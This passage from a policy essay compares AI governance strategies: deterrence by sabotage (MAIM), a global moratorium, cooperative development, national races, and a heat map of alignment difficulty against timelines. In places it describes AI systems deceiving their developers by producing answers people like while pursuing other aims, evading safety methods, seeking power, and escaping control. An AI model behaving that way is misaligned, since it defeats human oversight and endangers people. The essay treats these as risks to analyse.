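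Hendrycks and colleagues point out that governments have considered sabotage before. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, had earlier proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But both countries built their bombs, and nobody attacked. These cases show that a threatened state will consider sabotage, but not that it will carry it out.

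Sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI developers, then move on to covert interference and then to open cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centres come near the top, and attacks on targets unrelated to AI come last. Superintelligence Strategy says that strikes would probably be unnecessary. If both sides understand the ladder, either is less likely to mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

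Superintelligence Strategy argues that probably no one could protect a large AI project from sabotage. No current defence can reliably protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground might take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could interfere during construction. Keeping out a major power's spies would take years and would mean removing many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. A rival could also threaten something else the country values. For these reasons, the paper argues that the standoff already exists and that governments only have to recognise it.

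Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect deterrence by sabotage to stay stable on its own. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might have been tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify large AI data centres. They would also put the data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that a government doesn't mistakenly attack one that only runs chatbots. AI systems might do some of the inspecting, since an AI could check a rival's code on site and report only whether the code broke the rules.

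Their measures fall into a simple pattern, in which states can either act alone or cooperate.

| | Acting alone | Acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what a rival is building | Espionage | Inspection and verification |
| Stopping it | Sabotage | A joint off-switch |

The policy of keeping AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists supports the standoff, since terrorists are harder to deter than governments. The policy of strengthening a state's own economy, for instance by making more chips at home, is difficult to reconcile with it. A country with huge stocks of chips and very capable AI programmers could quickly move to automated AI research, so its rivals would have little time to notice the change.

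### Control as a continuing process

Hendrycks and colleagues are nearly as pessimistic as MIRI about the danger of an unrestrained race. They expect people to lose control of a full-speed intelligence recursion even with the best existing safeguards. They are less worried about a single AI system, which they think developers can control reasonably well today if they apply several methods carefully.

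A recursion is harder to manage because it involves a population of AI systems in which each generation designs the next. Superintelligence Strategy compares managing it to steering a large institution that can drift away from its purpose. Developers could limit what each system can do, isolate the systems from outside networks, and have some of them watch the others. But these safeguards would have to change as fast as the systems did, so AI would have to do much of the safety research. People could review the important decisions, but that would slow everything down to human speed. No one could rehearse the later stages without risking disaster.

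*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that control has to be a continuing process, which no single technical solution will complete. MIRI describes a set of hard problems that researchers must solve before anyone builds superintelligence. If *Superintelligence Strategy* is right, a halt that waits for a complete solution will never end, and the quality of the institution in charge matters as much as the quality of the science. But this view doesn't make it easier to say when a recursion would be safe to begin.

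Superintelligence Strategy suggests a standard for acceptable risk that comes from the first atomic test. Some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay near that figure and worry that leaders in a race would accept a risk above 10%. Compton's colleagues could calculate how a fireball behaves, but nobody can calculate how AI systems doing research will behave after ten generations, so a government that took the three-in-a-million standard seriously would be enforcing something like a halt for a long time.

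The standoff is temporary. In the paper's conclusion, AI spreads through the economy, countries grow richer, and their leaders find that they have more to gain from trade and better relations. During this détente, states would begin a slow recursion that would eventually produce superintelligence. They would supervise it multilaterally, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits.

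Shared supervision is very close to a joint project, which is odd because Superintelligence Strategy gives an international consortium only one sentence. The paper moves from mutual threats to shared supervision in a single paragraph. The détente of the 1970s lasted about ten years and produced arms treaties, but the superpowers never opened a weapons laboratory together.

### Whether rivals could see the danger coming

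One early reviewer accepted that superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not building it, regardless of its effect on humanity, but noted that MAIM is both necessary and sufficient only if various assumptions hold. Most later criticism concerns the assumptions that rivals can see what the other side is doing and that they can stop it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the plan with a checklist for successful deterrence. A state needs a red line that its rival can't get around, that outsiders can monitor and that both sides understand. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that a rival could easily approach the line in small steps, because AI already speeds up AI research and each new model speeds it up a little more. Setting the line earlier doesn't help much,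 since a model that programs better will usually be better at AI research too, whatever its developers intended.

The plan is also circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI thinks states could avoid this only by threatening things that have no clear connection with dangerous AI, which a rival would reasonably regard as blackmail. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* admits.

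The main reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), notes that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough to interfere. It also argues that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals, for example, have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how devastating the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. A state that misjudges the line will learn of its mistake through a mild act of sabotage.

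This deals well with vagueness but less well with secrecy. Everyone can see a blackout across half of America, even if nobody knows beforehand whether it would count as an act of war. But a rival can't tell from outside whether the AIs in a data centre are writing software for customers or designing their successors. The best answer in Superintelligence Strategy is that security at most AI companies is so lax that foreign governments can find out. That may be true for now, but then the standoff gets less stable if the companies improve their security, which they have many other reasons to do.

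### Whether sabotage would stop anything

In its original form, MAIM assumes that rivals will disable a dangerous project before it is finished. MIRI thinks they would only delay it. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, and their hardware is spread over many sites. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two series of war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept going at a slower pace. MIRI's essayist knew of no game in which even physical strikes had stopped AI development, but admits the sample is small.

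Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter states. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

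Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. The government would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They still expect most states to back down, but slowing the project of a state that doesn't is a more modest aim than disabling it.

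A delay can still matter because six months of disruption would erase the lead of American models, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about six months. But if each side slows the other equally, the race stays as close as it was, and neither has more room to stop for safety. Both would reach superintelligence later, perhaps with damaged systems that nobody fully trusts. The extra months would help only if somebody used them for alignment research.

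Some critics doubt that sabotage would be necessary. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could become enormous once AI does the research. Delaney later added, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, that China might also keep up by stealing American models, though a chip shortage could still hold it back.

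### Whether the standoff would be stable

The name MAIM deliberately recalls MAD, or mutual assured destruction. MAD kept the peace because each superpower could still retaliate in kind after a nuclear attack, so neither gained by going first. Under MAIM, a state has to go first, because an attack is too late once the rival has superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that this inverts the logic of MAD. The RAND commentary had already warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity and may start a war over a misunderstanding.

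Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption and say they intended the nuclear parallel only as a teaching aid. They prefer to compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is worrying because China, unlike Iran, has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate.

Their better argument is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. A frightened government might attack a rival's data centres even if MAIM had never been proposed, and agreed rules, hotlines and inspections would make that less likely. This is partly right, but the plan also asks states to improve their means of sabotage and to leave their own data centres exposed, which makes an early attack easier and more tempting. Until the inspections are in place, it's hard to tell whether they would reduce the danger more than larger arsenals would increase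 it.

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite, a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would disperse and harden its data centres so that an attack would achieve little, watch China's progress closely, and avoid falling far behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient without disrupting American technological progress.

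The two sides disagree mostly about the speed and shape of AI progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither country gains power over the other at any single moment. If so, neither has much reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that governments can't stake their survival on gradual progress, because several leading AI companies are planning for a recursion.

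Resilience also does little about misalignment. Mazarr includes work on alignment and control among many protective measures, but a strategy that makes both countries feel safe enough to keep building would be a disaster if neither can control the AI it builds. The RAND approach will appeal much more to readers who expect alignment to be manageable than to those who agree with MIRI.

### What the odds might be

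Delaney also quantifies the debate, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. MAIM then works only if three things happen.

For deterrence to work, China has to expect that American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that it will expect this. Many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and nuclear weapons might protect China even if they do. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it acts seriously enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that deterrence works.

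These are one analyst's guesses, but they are useful because readers can see where they disagree. The method may undercount success because Delaney's second condition requires actual attacks. A perfect deterrent would never need any, since the United States would see the danger and not race. Delaney mentions this possibility but doesn't give it a separate number.

Even if MAIM is likely to work, people may not want it to. Delaney compares a nuclear war, a long slowdown that leads to a shared future, and an American race that leads to an American future. Either future is worth something only if developers solve alignment.

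Whether racing or deterrence scores higher depends on the chance of alignment, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an American-led future is worth 100, a shared one 80, and a nuclear war or a misaligned superintelligence 0. Racing leads to the American-led future, while deterrence leads to a slowdown and the shared future but carries a 10% risk of nuclear war. If the chance of alignment is 90% in a race and 95% after a slowdown, racing scores 90 and deterrence about 68. If the chances are 5% and 40%, racing scores 5 and deterrence about 29.

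The two strategies also lead to opposite practical advice. Someone who prefers deterrence should want data centres in remote places, with security weak enough for Chinese spies to see what is going on, while someone who prefers an American race should want hardened data centres and a promise of severe retaliation. Delaney thinks both should support research on alignment and on ways to verify an agreement.

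### How close this comes to a halt

Barnett and Scher argue that mutual inspection would give rivals most of what they need for an Off Switch, and Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe their measures as scaffolding for enforceable agreements. They don't believe wary rivals would accept a halt without some means of detecting and stopping violations.

| | MAIM with inspections | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|
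| What states forbid | Bids for dominance, above all fully automated AI research | Frontier AI development |
| What continues | Most other AI progress, including military uses | Existing AI, and narrow AI for fields such as medicine |
| Last resort | Sabotage or attack by any threatened state | In MIRI's draft agreement, targeted force against illegal facilities |
| How it ends | Better relations, then a slow and supervised recursion | Justified confidence that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe |

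A moratorium and deterrence by sabotage both ultimately depend on force. This weakens the case *Superintelligence Strategy* makes against a moratorium, since it says states will break a treaty "without the threat of force" and then proposes a system that supplies the threat. Its remaining argument is that frightened states would threaten each other first and then agree on rules to end the threats, whereas a treaty asks them to cooperate before they have felt any pressure.

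The bigger practical difference is where to draw the red line. MIRI would repair MAIM by drawing it much earlier, when a state makes advanced chips or concentrates them in large data centres. Outsiders can see factories and large buildings, and a state that crossed this line would still be a long way from superintelligence. Deterrence would then prevent advanced AI altogether, so states would be enforcing a halt by threats. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier red lines, but they don't commit to any.

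States have more reason to resist the earlier line, because they would have to give up most of the economic and military benefits of better AI. They would give up little under a late line until AI development reached it, but by then the leading country may be months from superintelligence and its rivals may have weeks to decide whether to attack.

A government that wanted only to avoid being dominated could accept a late red line for sabotage, provided its rival never got far ahead. A government that feared misalignment would need an earlier line, because two equally matched countries can lose control of their AI as easily as one. Barnett and Scher warned that such countries might also stop fearing each other and build dangerous systems anyway, unless inspectors were told to look for unsafe AI as well as cheating.

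### Deterrence with a central body

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, tried to deal with this by adding an institution much like MAGIC. It argues that MAIM could stop states from getting ahead in AI itself but not from competing over how they use it. Each state would still hurry to automate its factories, army and civil service, and would remove people from decisions because people are slow.

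The proposed body would gather most of the world's frontier compute into a few guarded sites and supervise all advanced development there. Its early form would follow the European Coal and Steel Community, which put key industries of recent enemies under a common authority in the 1950s. The body would use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences, and would monitor what members did with the systems it developed. As conditions stabilised, states would regain control of more of the compute, perhaps in shares that took account of population.

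Deterrence is partly meant to restrain the body itself. Member states would hold remote off-switches, which a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could use to shut down a dangerous project. As a last resort, a single state could attack the sites, which would be in remote places for that reason. MAGIC has no comparable protection against its own leaders.

The low threshold would allow blackmail. Once hospitals and power companies depend on those data centres, 30% of the members could threaten to turn them off in an unrelated dispute. The author suggests the threshold might have to be higher, possibly above half. That would make blackmail harder but would also let a majority protect a dangerous project from everything short of an attack.

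Under the proposal, France, Britain and other European states would create the system by starting a coalition and warning others, in deliberately vague terms, that they might intervene against advanced AI developed outside a cooperative framework. Their measures would escalate from trade restrictions to sabotage and, in the extreme case, missile strikes, even on an ally. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, so others would take their warnings somewhat seriously, but it is much harder to believe that either would fire missiles at American data centres. According to the proposal, France probably wouldn't begin applying such pressure until AI had already automated much of AI research. By then the race would be at its fastest, and the new body would still have to take control of the chips.

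## How the ranking changes with alignment difficulty and timelines

Most of these plans start from a view of how hard alignment is and argue for one policy. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) instead assesses which of three strategies would be best if alignment were easy, moderately hard or very hard, and if transformative AI were close or far away. It defines transformative AI as AI that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task, which is close to Barnett and Scher's description of AGI.

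### Three strategies

Under *Cooperative Development*, many developers keep building AI under national and international rules. The rules give trustworthy developers a head start, which they use to build defences such as better cybersecurity and faster responses to new diseases. Martin and colleagues expect dangerous AI to spread to many people eventually, so the length of the head start matters most. Aligned systems would also do jobs that misaligned ones might otherwise do, and AI advisers would help governments avoid misreading each other.

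Under *Strategic Advantage*, the United States or a small group of allies takes over its leading AI companies and races to build aligned AI first. This is roughly Aschenbrenner's plan. It appeals to people who think that dangerous AI will spread faster than any defence, or that China will never cooperate in good faith. One author, replying to a critic online, was more concerned with whether central control by anybody is better than letting malicious people get the technology, and said that the best argument for the plan isn't that American control would be better than Chinese control.

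Under a *Global Moratorium*, states stop or slow AI development above some capability level, mostly by controlling chips and large training runs. *A Narrow Path* is the most detailed example. A milder version would start only when AI showed an agreed danger sign, such as the ability to do all AI research by itself.

Martin and colleagues judge the results first by whether they avoid extinction and a permanent future in which suffering outweighs happiness, and second by whether they avoid permanent authoritarian rule. They also prefer not to make even good values permanent, because later generations might improve on them. This preference counts against any plan that gives one government lasting control.

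### Ten levels of difficulty

The scale comes from Martin's earlier article, *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which builds on a suggestion by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Each level is defined by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without clearly bad goals |
| 2 | Careful feedback from people |
| 3 | Human feedback plus feedback written by AI |
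| 4 | Methods that let people supervise work they can't check unaided |
| 5 | The same, improved by AI research assistants |
| 6 | Supervision that also examines a system's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that developers can still contain |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise |
| 9 | A new kind of AI that replaces deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

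Martin and colleagues call levels 1 to 3 of alignment difficulty easy, because current methods would be enough. At levels 4 to 7, methods that are still experimental would work. Levels 8 to 10 need a fundamentally new approach, or have no solution.

The levels differ largely in how well an AI could deceive its developers. Up to level 3, developers can rely on good behaviour in training. From level 4, a system that knows people are judging it may learn to produce answers they like while pursuing something else. At level 6, even perfect judgment of its behaviour wouldn't fix this, so developers have to examine the system's internal workings. From level 8, a system's abilities jump suddenly, and it then evades the methods that worked on weaker systems.

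The levels are in order but not evenly spaced. Martin suspects a big jump between levels 5 and 6 and another between 7 and 8. So someone who thinks the true level is either 2 or 8 shouldn't average them and plan for level 5.

### The heat map

Martin and colleagues combine the scale with three timeline bands: short (under 5 years), medium (5 to 20) and long (over 20). They show the results as a heat map, with colours marking the preferred strategy. The table below follows their written explanation, with a question mark where that explanation is ambiguous.

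| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if the timeline is extremely short (?) | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium (?) | Cooperative Development or Strategic Advantage (?) | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard (8–10) | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium, at least up to ten years (?) | Cooperative Development |

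The top left cell is ambiguous because the paper's summary recommends Strategic Advantage, while its moratorium chapter calls a moratorium the best approach whenever timelines are short. For very hard alignment, the summary recommends a moratorium on medium timelines, but the chapter mentions only timelines under ten years. Levels 4 and 7 are also hard to place. Level 4 counts as easy in the discussion of Cooperative Development, and level 7 falls between the recommendations for levels 5 and 6 and those for level 8 and above.

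In the right-hand column, Cooperative Development surprisingly ranks first even at level 10, where the aligned AI its defences rely on would be impossible. The paper gives two reasons: researchers might discover a safer kind of AI in 20 years, and campaigners who push for a moratorium too early might use up their political support. Only the second reason applies at level 10. The column is best read as advice about what to do now, since a world at level 10 would still need a moratorium before anyone finished building transformative AI.

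The heat map assumes that the reader starts with no preference among the strategies and that Strategic Advantage would not cause a world war. The paper acknowledges that the first assumption is unrealistic but uses it to isolate the effect of alignment difficulty and timelines. A reader who does expect such a war should rate Strategic Advantage lower everywhere on the map, though by slightly less where alignment is easy and timelines are short.

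Martin and colleagues also assume that all three strategies are feasible, meaning that good-faith dealings with China are possible, regulators can write rules that work, and states can agree to slow down if the evidence is strong enough. They separately rank the strategies by how easily people working on AI governance could persuade decision-makers to adopt them. Cooperative Development comes first because governments had already set up AI safety institutes and reporting rules by 2024. Strategic Advantage comes second and a moratorium last. This ranking doesn't affect the heat map, which, like MIRI's table, treats a moratorium as if governments had already put one in place.

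According to the paper, people may exaggerate the difficulty of a moratorium, because controlling chips would build on existing export controls and the other strategies involve equally daunting tasks. The comparison with export controls is weaker than it looks, because a government uses those controls against its rivals, while a moratorium would also require it to restrain its own companies.

### Three cases

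Suppose first that alignment is at level 2 and transformative AI is four years away. Human feedback works, so any competent developer, including a dictator's, can build an AI that does what its owner wants. Four years is too little time for society to prepare, because a whole population has to adopt a defence while an attacker needs only one working weapon. Martin and colleagues therefore favour Strategic Advantage, in which one project keeps the technology out of general circulation and reacts quickly to new threats. If time is even shorter, they lean towards a moratorium. Their example of an extremely short timeline, given in December 2024, was 2027.

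At level 6 with ten years to go, a system can pass every behavioural test and still be deceiving its developers. A regulator would have trouble telling whether a company had been careful or just lucky, and *How difficult is AI alignment*, a follow-up article on the scale, finds that verifying alignment gets harder at higher levels. The explanation of the heat map favours nationalisation at levels 5 and 6, even on longer timelines, because a central project can require rigour and spend as much as it chooses on alignment research. The paper's summary instead prefers a more sophisticated form of Cooperative Development, because ten years is enough time to design better rules.

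The summary's answer fits the rest of the analysis better. Martin and colleagues warn that a race started too early speeds up AI development and provokes rivals without securing a lead. A government with ten years can begin with cooperation and nationalise later, but it can't easily undo a race.

In the last case, alignment difficulty is at level 9 and transformative AI is four years away. At this level, deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, can't produce an aligned transformative AI, and four years is very little time to invent a replacement. Martin and colleagues call competition in this case a "suicide race" because every developer's system would seek power for its own ends, no matter who built it or why. MIRI makes nearly the same claim when it says that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, but MIRI thinks this is likely true, while Martin and colleagues apply it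 only at the top of the difficulty scale.

If alignment is hard and timelines are short, a moratorium is the only sensible choice, but it is also very hard to arrange because governments have the least time to agree on one and set up enforcement. They may also lack evidence of the danger. Above level 7 of alignment difficulty, the worst behaviour appears too suddenly for anyone to respond, or only after developers deploy the system, so there may be no small disaster to alarm people beforehand. Martin wants researchers to test frontier systems rigorously, partly to show governments that the danger is real.

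### Acting without knowing the level

The heat map shows which option a government should prefer if it knows how hard alignment is and how much time remains, but no government knows either. A commenter on the paper objected that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, because misalignment would be far worse than delay. One of the authors replied that the preferences assumed certainty, and agreed that a calculation with full probabilities would probably favour a moratorium more than the heat map does. The author added that an attempted moratorium could end just as badly if careful developers lost their lead and somebody else built a misaligned AI.

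Invented scores show how both points can be right. Suppose transformative AI is four years away, with a 70% chance that alignment is at level 2 and a 30% chance that it is at level 9. If racing scores 100 at level 2 and 0 at level 9, it averages 70. A moratorium that holds scores 80 rather than 100 at both levels because it delays the benefits. It still beats racing, even though easy alignment is more than twice as likely as hard alignment. But if a failed moratorium scores 40 at level 2 and 0 at level 9, it averages 28, and attempting a moratorium beats racing only if it has more than about an 81% chance of holding.

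### Changing course later

Since nobody can be sure how difficult alignment is, it helps to choose a strategy that governments can change later. Martin and colleagues think Cooperative Development is the most flexible. Governments could turn it into a moratorium by gradually tightening the rules on frontier models, or into Strategic Advantage by nationalising their companies. A race is much harder to leave, because it destroys the trust that Cooperative Development and a moratorium need. They treat Cooperative Development as the default partly for this flexibility, but mainly because they think it carries the fewest risks of its own. It doesn't concentrate all the power in one project, as Strategic Advantage does, or give up the technology's benefits, as a moratorium does.

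A moratorium could later give way to Cooperative Development, but it risks creating a hardware overhang. If companies keep improving chips while frontier research stands still, developers will have far more computing power when the moratorium ends. For example, if the computation a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, the same budget would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year moratorium. Years of delayed progress might then arrive within months. One suggestion is to lift the limits gradually. Restricting chip production as well would reduce the overhang, but it would do more harm to everyone who uses chips for other things.

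The paper considers a switch from a moratorium to Strategic Advantage infeasible. That may be true of a planned switch, but if a moratorium collapsed, states could easily start racing to make up for lost time.

A moratorium could also fail because only the most cautious developers obey its limits. Those developers would then fall behind, and couldn't finish the defences that Cooperative Development needs or keep the lead that Strategic Advantage needs. For this reason, Martin and colleagues say a failed moratorium may be much worse than none.

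This objection is serious at the lower levels of the scale, where a careful developer's lead is useful. At level 9 the lead doesn't help, because the careful developer would fail too, but a few extra years of research might help. One author accepted this limit on the objection in the online discussion, saying that a half-successful moratorium is the worst result if alignment is feasible.

### Where Strategic Advantage and joint projects belong

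Strategic Advantage should do best when alignment is moderately difficult. Compared with Cooperative Development, it looks better as alignment gets harder, since regulators can no longer check whether companies are being careful; compared with a moratorium, it looks better as alignment gets easier, since the winner is more likely to control what it builds. Two seemingly contradictory statements in the paper can therefore both be true: its summary says the strategy suits easy alignment, and its account of the heat map says the strategy gains favour as alignment gets harder. The paper's abstract associates Strategic Advantage with moderate difficulty and short timelines.

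Even there, the argument isn't secure. Martin and colleagues say a national project would be free to do as much alignment research as it wants, but they also list pressure to cut back on safety as a drawback, especially when alignment is harder. The project has this freedom only if it is well ahead of its rivals, so at level 6, a project with a two-year lead and one with a two-month lead shouldn't have the same colour on the chart.

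The balance between attack and defence could also change the ranking. If AI makes attacks much easier than defence, Cooperative Development looks too weak, because it lets dangerous AI spread. A reply in the discussion of *How difficult is AI alignment* calls this balance perhaps the most important factor overall and extremely difficult to predict.

The heat map has no separate category for a joint project like MAGIC. It counts a coalition of American allies as Strategic Advantage, which fits MacAskill's plan reasonably well, since the United States would hold just over half the shares. That category doesn't fit a laboratory that China helps to run. Such a laboratory would concentrate power, as a national project does, but it would remove the main reason for an arms race. MAGIC's ban on other developers would also need the same enforcement as a moratorium. A reader who applied the chart's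 coalition rating to MAGIC would wrongly include the risk of provoking China, which is supposed to be a member.

### Which timelines remain plausible

Counting from December 2026, the short band ends in late 2031 and the medium band ends in late 2046. Recent forecasts fall in these two bands.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved firmly into the short band in November. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason for the change. In 2024 models could barely solve high school competition problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research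 suits these systems even better than mathematics does, because companies care whether a new method measurably improves a model and have little need for new theory.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, expect even faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Once it arrives, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

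In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives roughly a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040, in the medium band. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. They differ mainly over whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research for long without more chips and more real data.

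Some evidence suggests caution about the shortest forecasts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This counts against the idea that AI can already replace researchers, but less strongly against Patel's forecast, since a company can make much progress through experiments with measurable results. Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), agrees with sceptics that models still lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

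Cooperative Development ranks first at every level of alignment difficulty only if transformative AI is more than 20 years away. A median of 2040 leaves some chance of that, but neither side of the debate treats it as likely. If Patel is right, the choice is between Strategic Advantage and a moratorium at almost every level of difficulty. Cooperative Development still ranks first on Erdil's view when alignment is easy, and perhaps when it is moderately hard.

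A person's position on the heat map also shifts as time passes, even if their beliefs don't change. Someone who expected transformative AI in late 2030 was in the medium band when the paper appeared and is now in the short band. A government that chose Cooperative Development in 2024 for its flexibility may soon need to use it.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, may be an example. Martin and colleagues listed him in 2024 as a supporter of Cooperative Development. By November 2026, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence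 explosion, and slowing down would then be too risky for the companies. This pause is much narrower than a global moratorium and is partly meant to protect a lead, so it would fall between two of the strategies Martin and colleagues describe.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, which matches the heat map's recommendation for people who expect longer timelines. But he and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. This advice is useful for anyone unsure which column of the heat map applies, because hostility now would make both Cooperative Development and a moratorium harder later.

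### Resilience instead of a grand strategy

Kapoor and colleagues question the assumption that whoever has the most capable AI will quickly gain the most power. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving fast, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. For instance, even if AI discovered drugs much faster, patients would still wait years for clinical trials. They think the useful question is how to speed up testing while keeping it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor gave an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

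They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and they consider resilience the most neglected. A resilient society keeps working after a shock such as a cyberattack on its hospitals. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. They also criticise the AI industry's strongest opponents for concentrating on slowing AI down. In their view, these opponents share the industry's belief that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle.

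Kapoor and colleagues' proposals overlap with Cooperative Development, which also accepts that AI will spread and tries to prepare defences. But their proposals put more weight on reforming institutions, whereas Cooperative Development relies on responsible developers to stay ahead and build aligned systems in time. Much of the institutional reform would be worthwhile at any level of alignment difficulty, and a government could start on it without China's consent.

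Strategic Advantage loses most of its appeal if the first country to build a very capable AI would still need years to turn it into military or economic power. A moratorium would also be harder to justify, since the same delays would give everyone time to notice and correct problems.

Their view is least reassuring for the lower left of the heat map, where alignment is very hard and time is short. A misaligned system might exploit slow institutions rather than wait for them to adopt it, and AI systems doing research inside one company could improve themselves without the cooperation of any hospital or court. Resilience would still help against a misaligned system's early, clumsy attempts to gain power. But the reforms that build resilience often take a decade, and Patel's forecast leaves about four years.

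## Whether hard alignment counts against a joint project too

Martin and colleagues' heat map doesn't rank a laboratory like MAGIC, which would do frontier work while everyone else was banned from it. If nobody can align a superintelligence, such a joint project could be almost as safe as a halt or almost as dangerous as a race, depending on what its scientists build.

### The objection to an exemption

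Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft treaty capping compute doesn't mention MAGIC, although their policy paper exempts that international laboratory from the cap. One critic of the draft thought adding the exemption would be a very bad idea. The critic argued that governments need a cap because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and an international laboratory knows no more about it than OpenAI or the US military. The critic expected the AI to escape control no matter who built it or how much security surrounded it.

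The critic applied the same reasoning to the level of the cap. If the cap is so low that a model slightly above it is certainly harmless, countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own, and there is no safety reason to refuse them. If a model above the cap might be dangerous, MAGIC shouldn't train one either.

The exemption could also be hard to defend in public. People can accept that some work is too dangerous for anybody, even if it could cure cancer, but the critic didn't think they would accept that it is too dangerous for them and fine for a more responsible group. This seems too pessimistic, because nearly every country has joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to build the bomb. India has never joined, partly because of that inequality.

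The argument about the cap is incomplete, because the danger also depends on how many developers exceed it. Suppose one training run just above the cap has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. The total risk is 1% if only MAGIC makes such a run, but about 26% if 30 companies make one each and the risks are independent. Governments could sensibly let one laboratory take that risk but not 30 companies. But if each run has a 90% chance of catastrophe, one run is nearly as dangerous as 30. So the critic is close to right if alignment is very hard, and much less so if careful builders usually succeed.

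### What a monopoly changes

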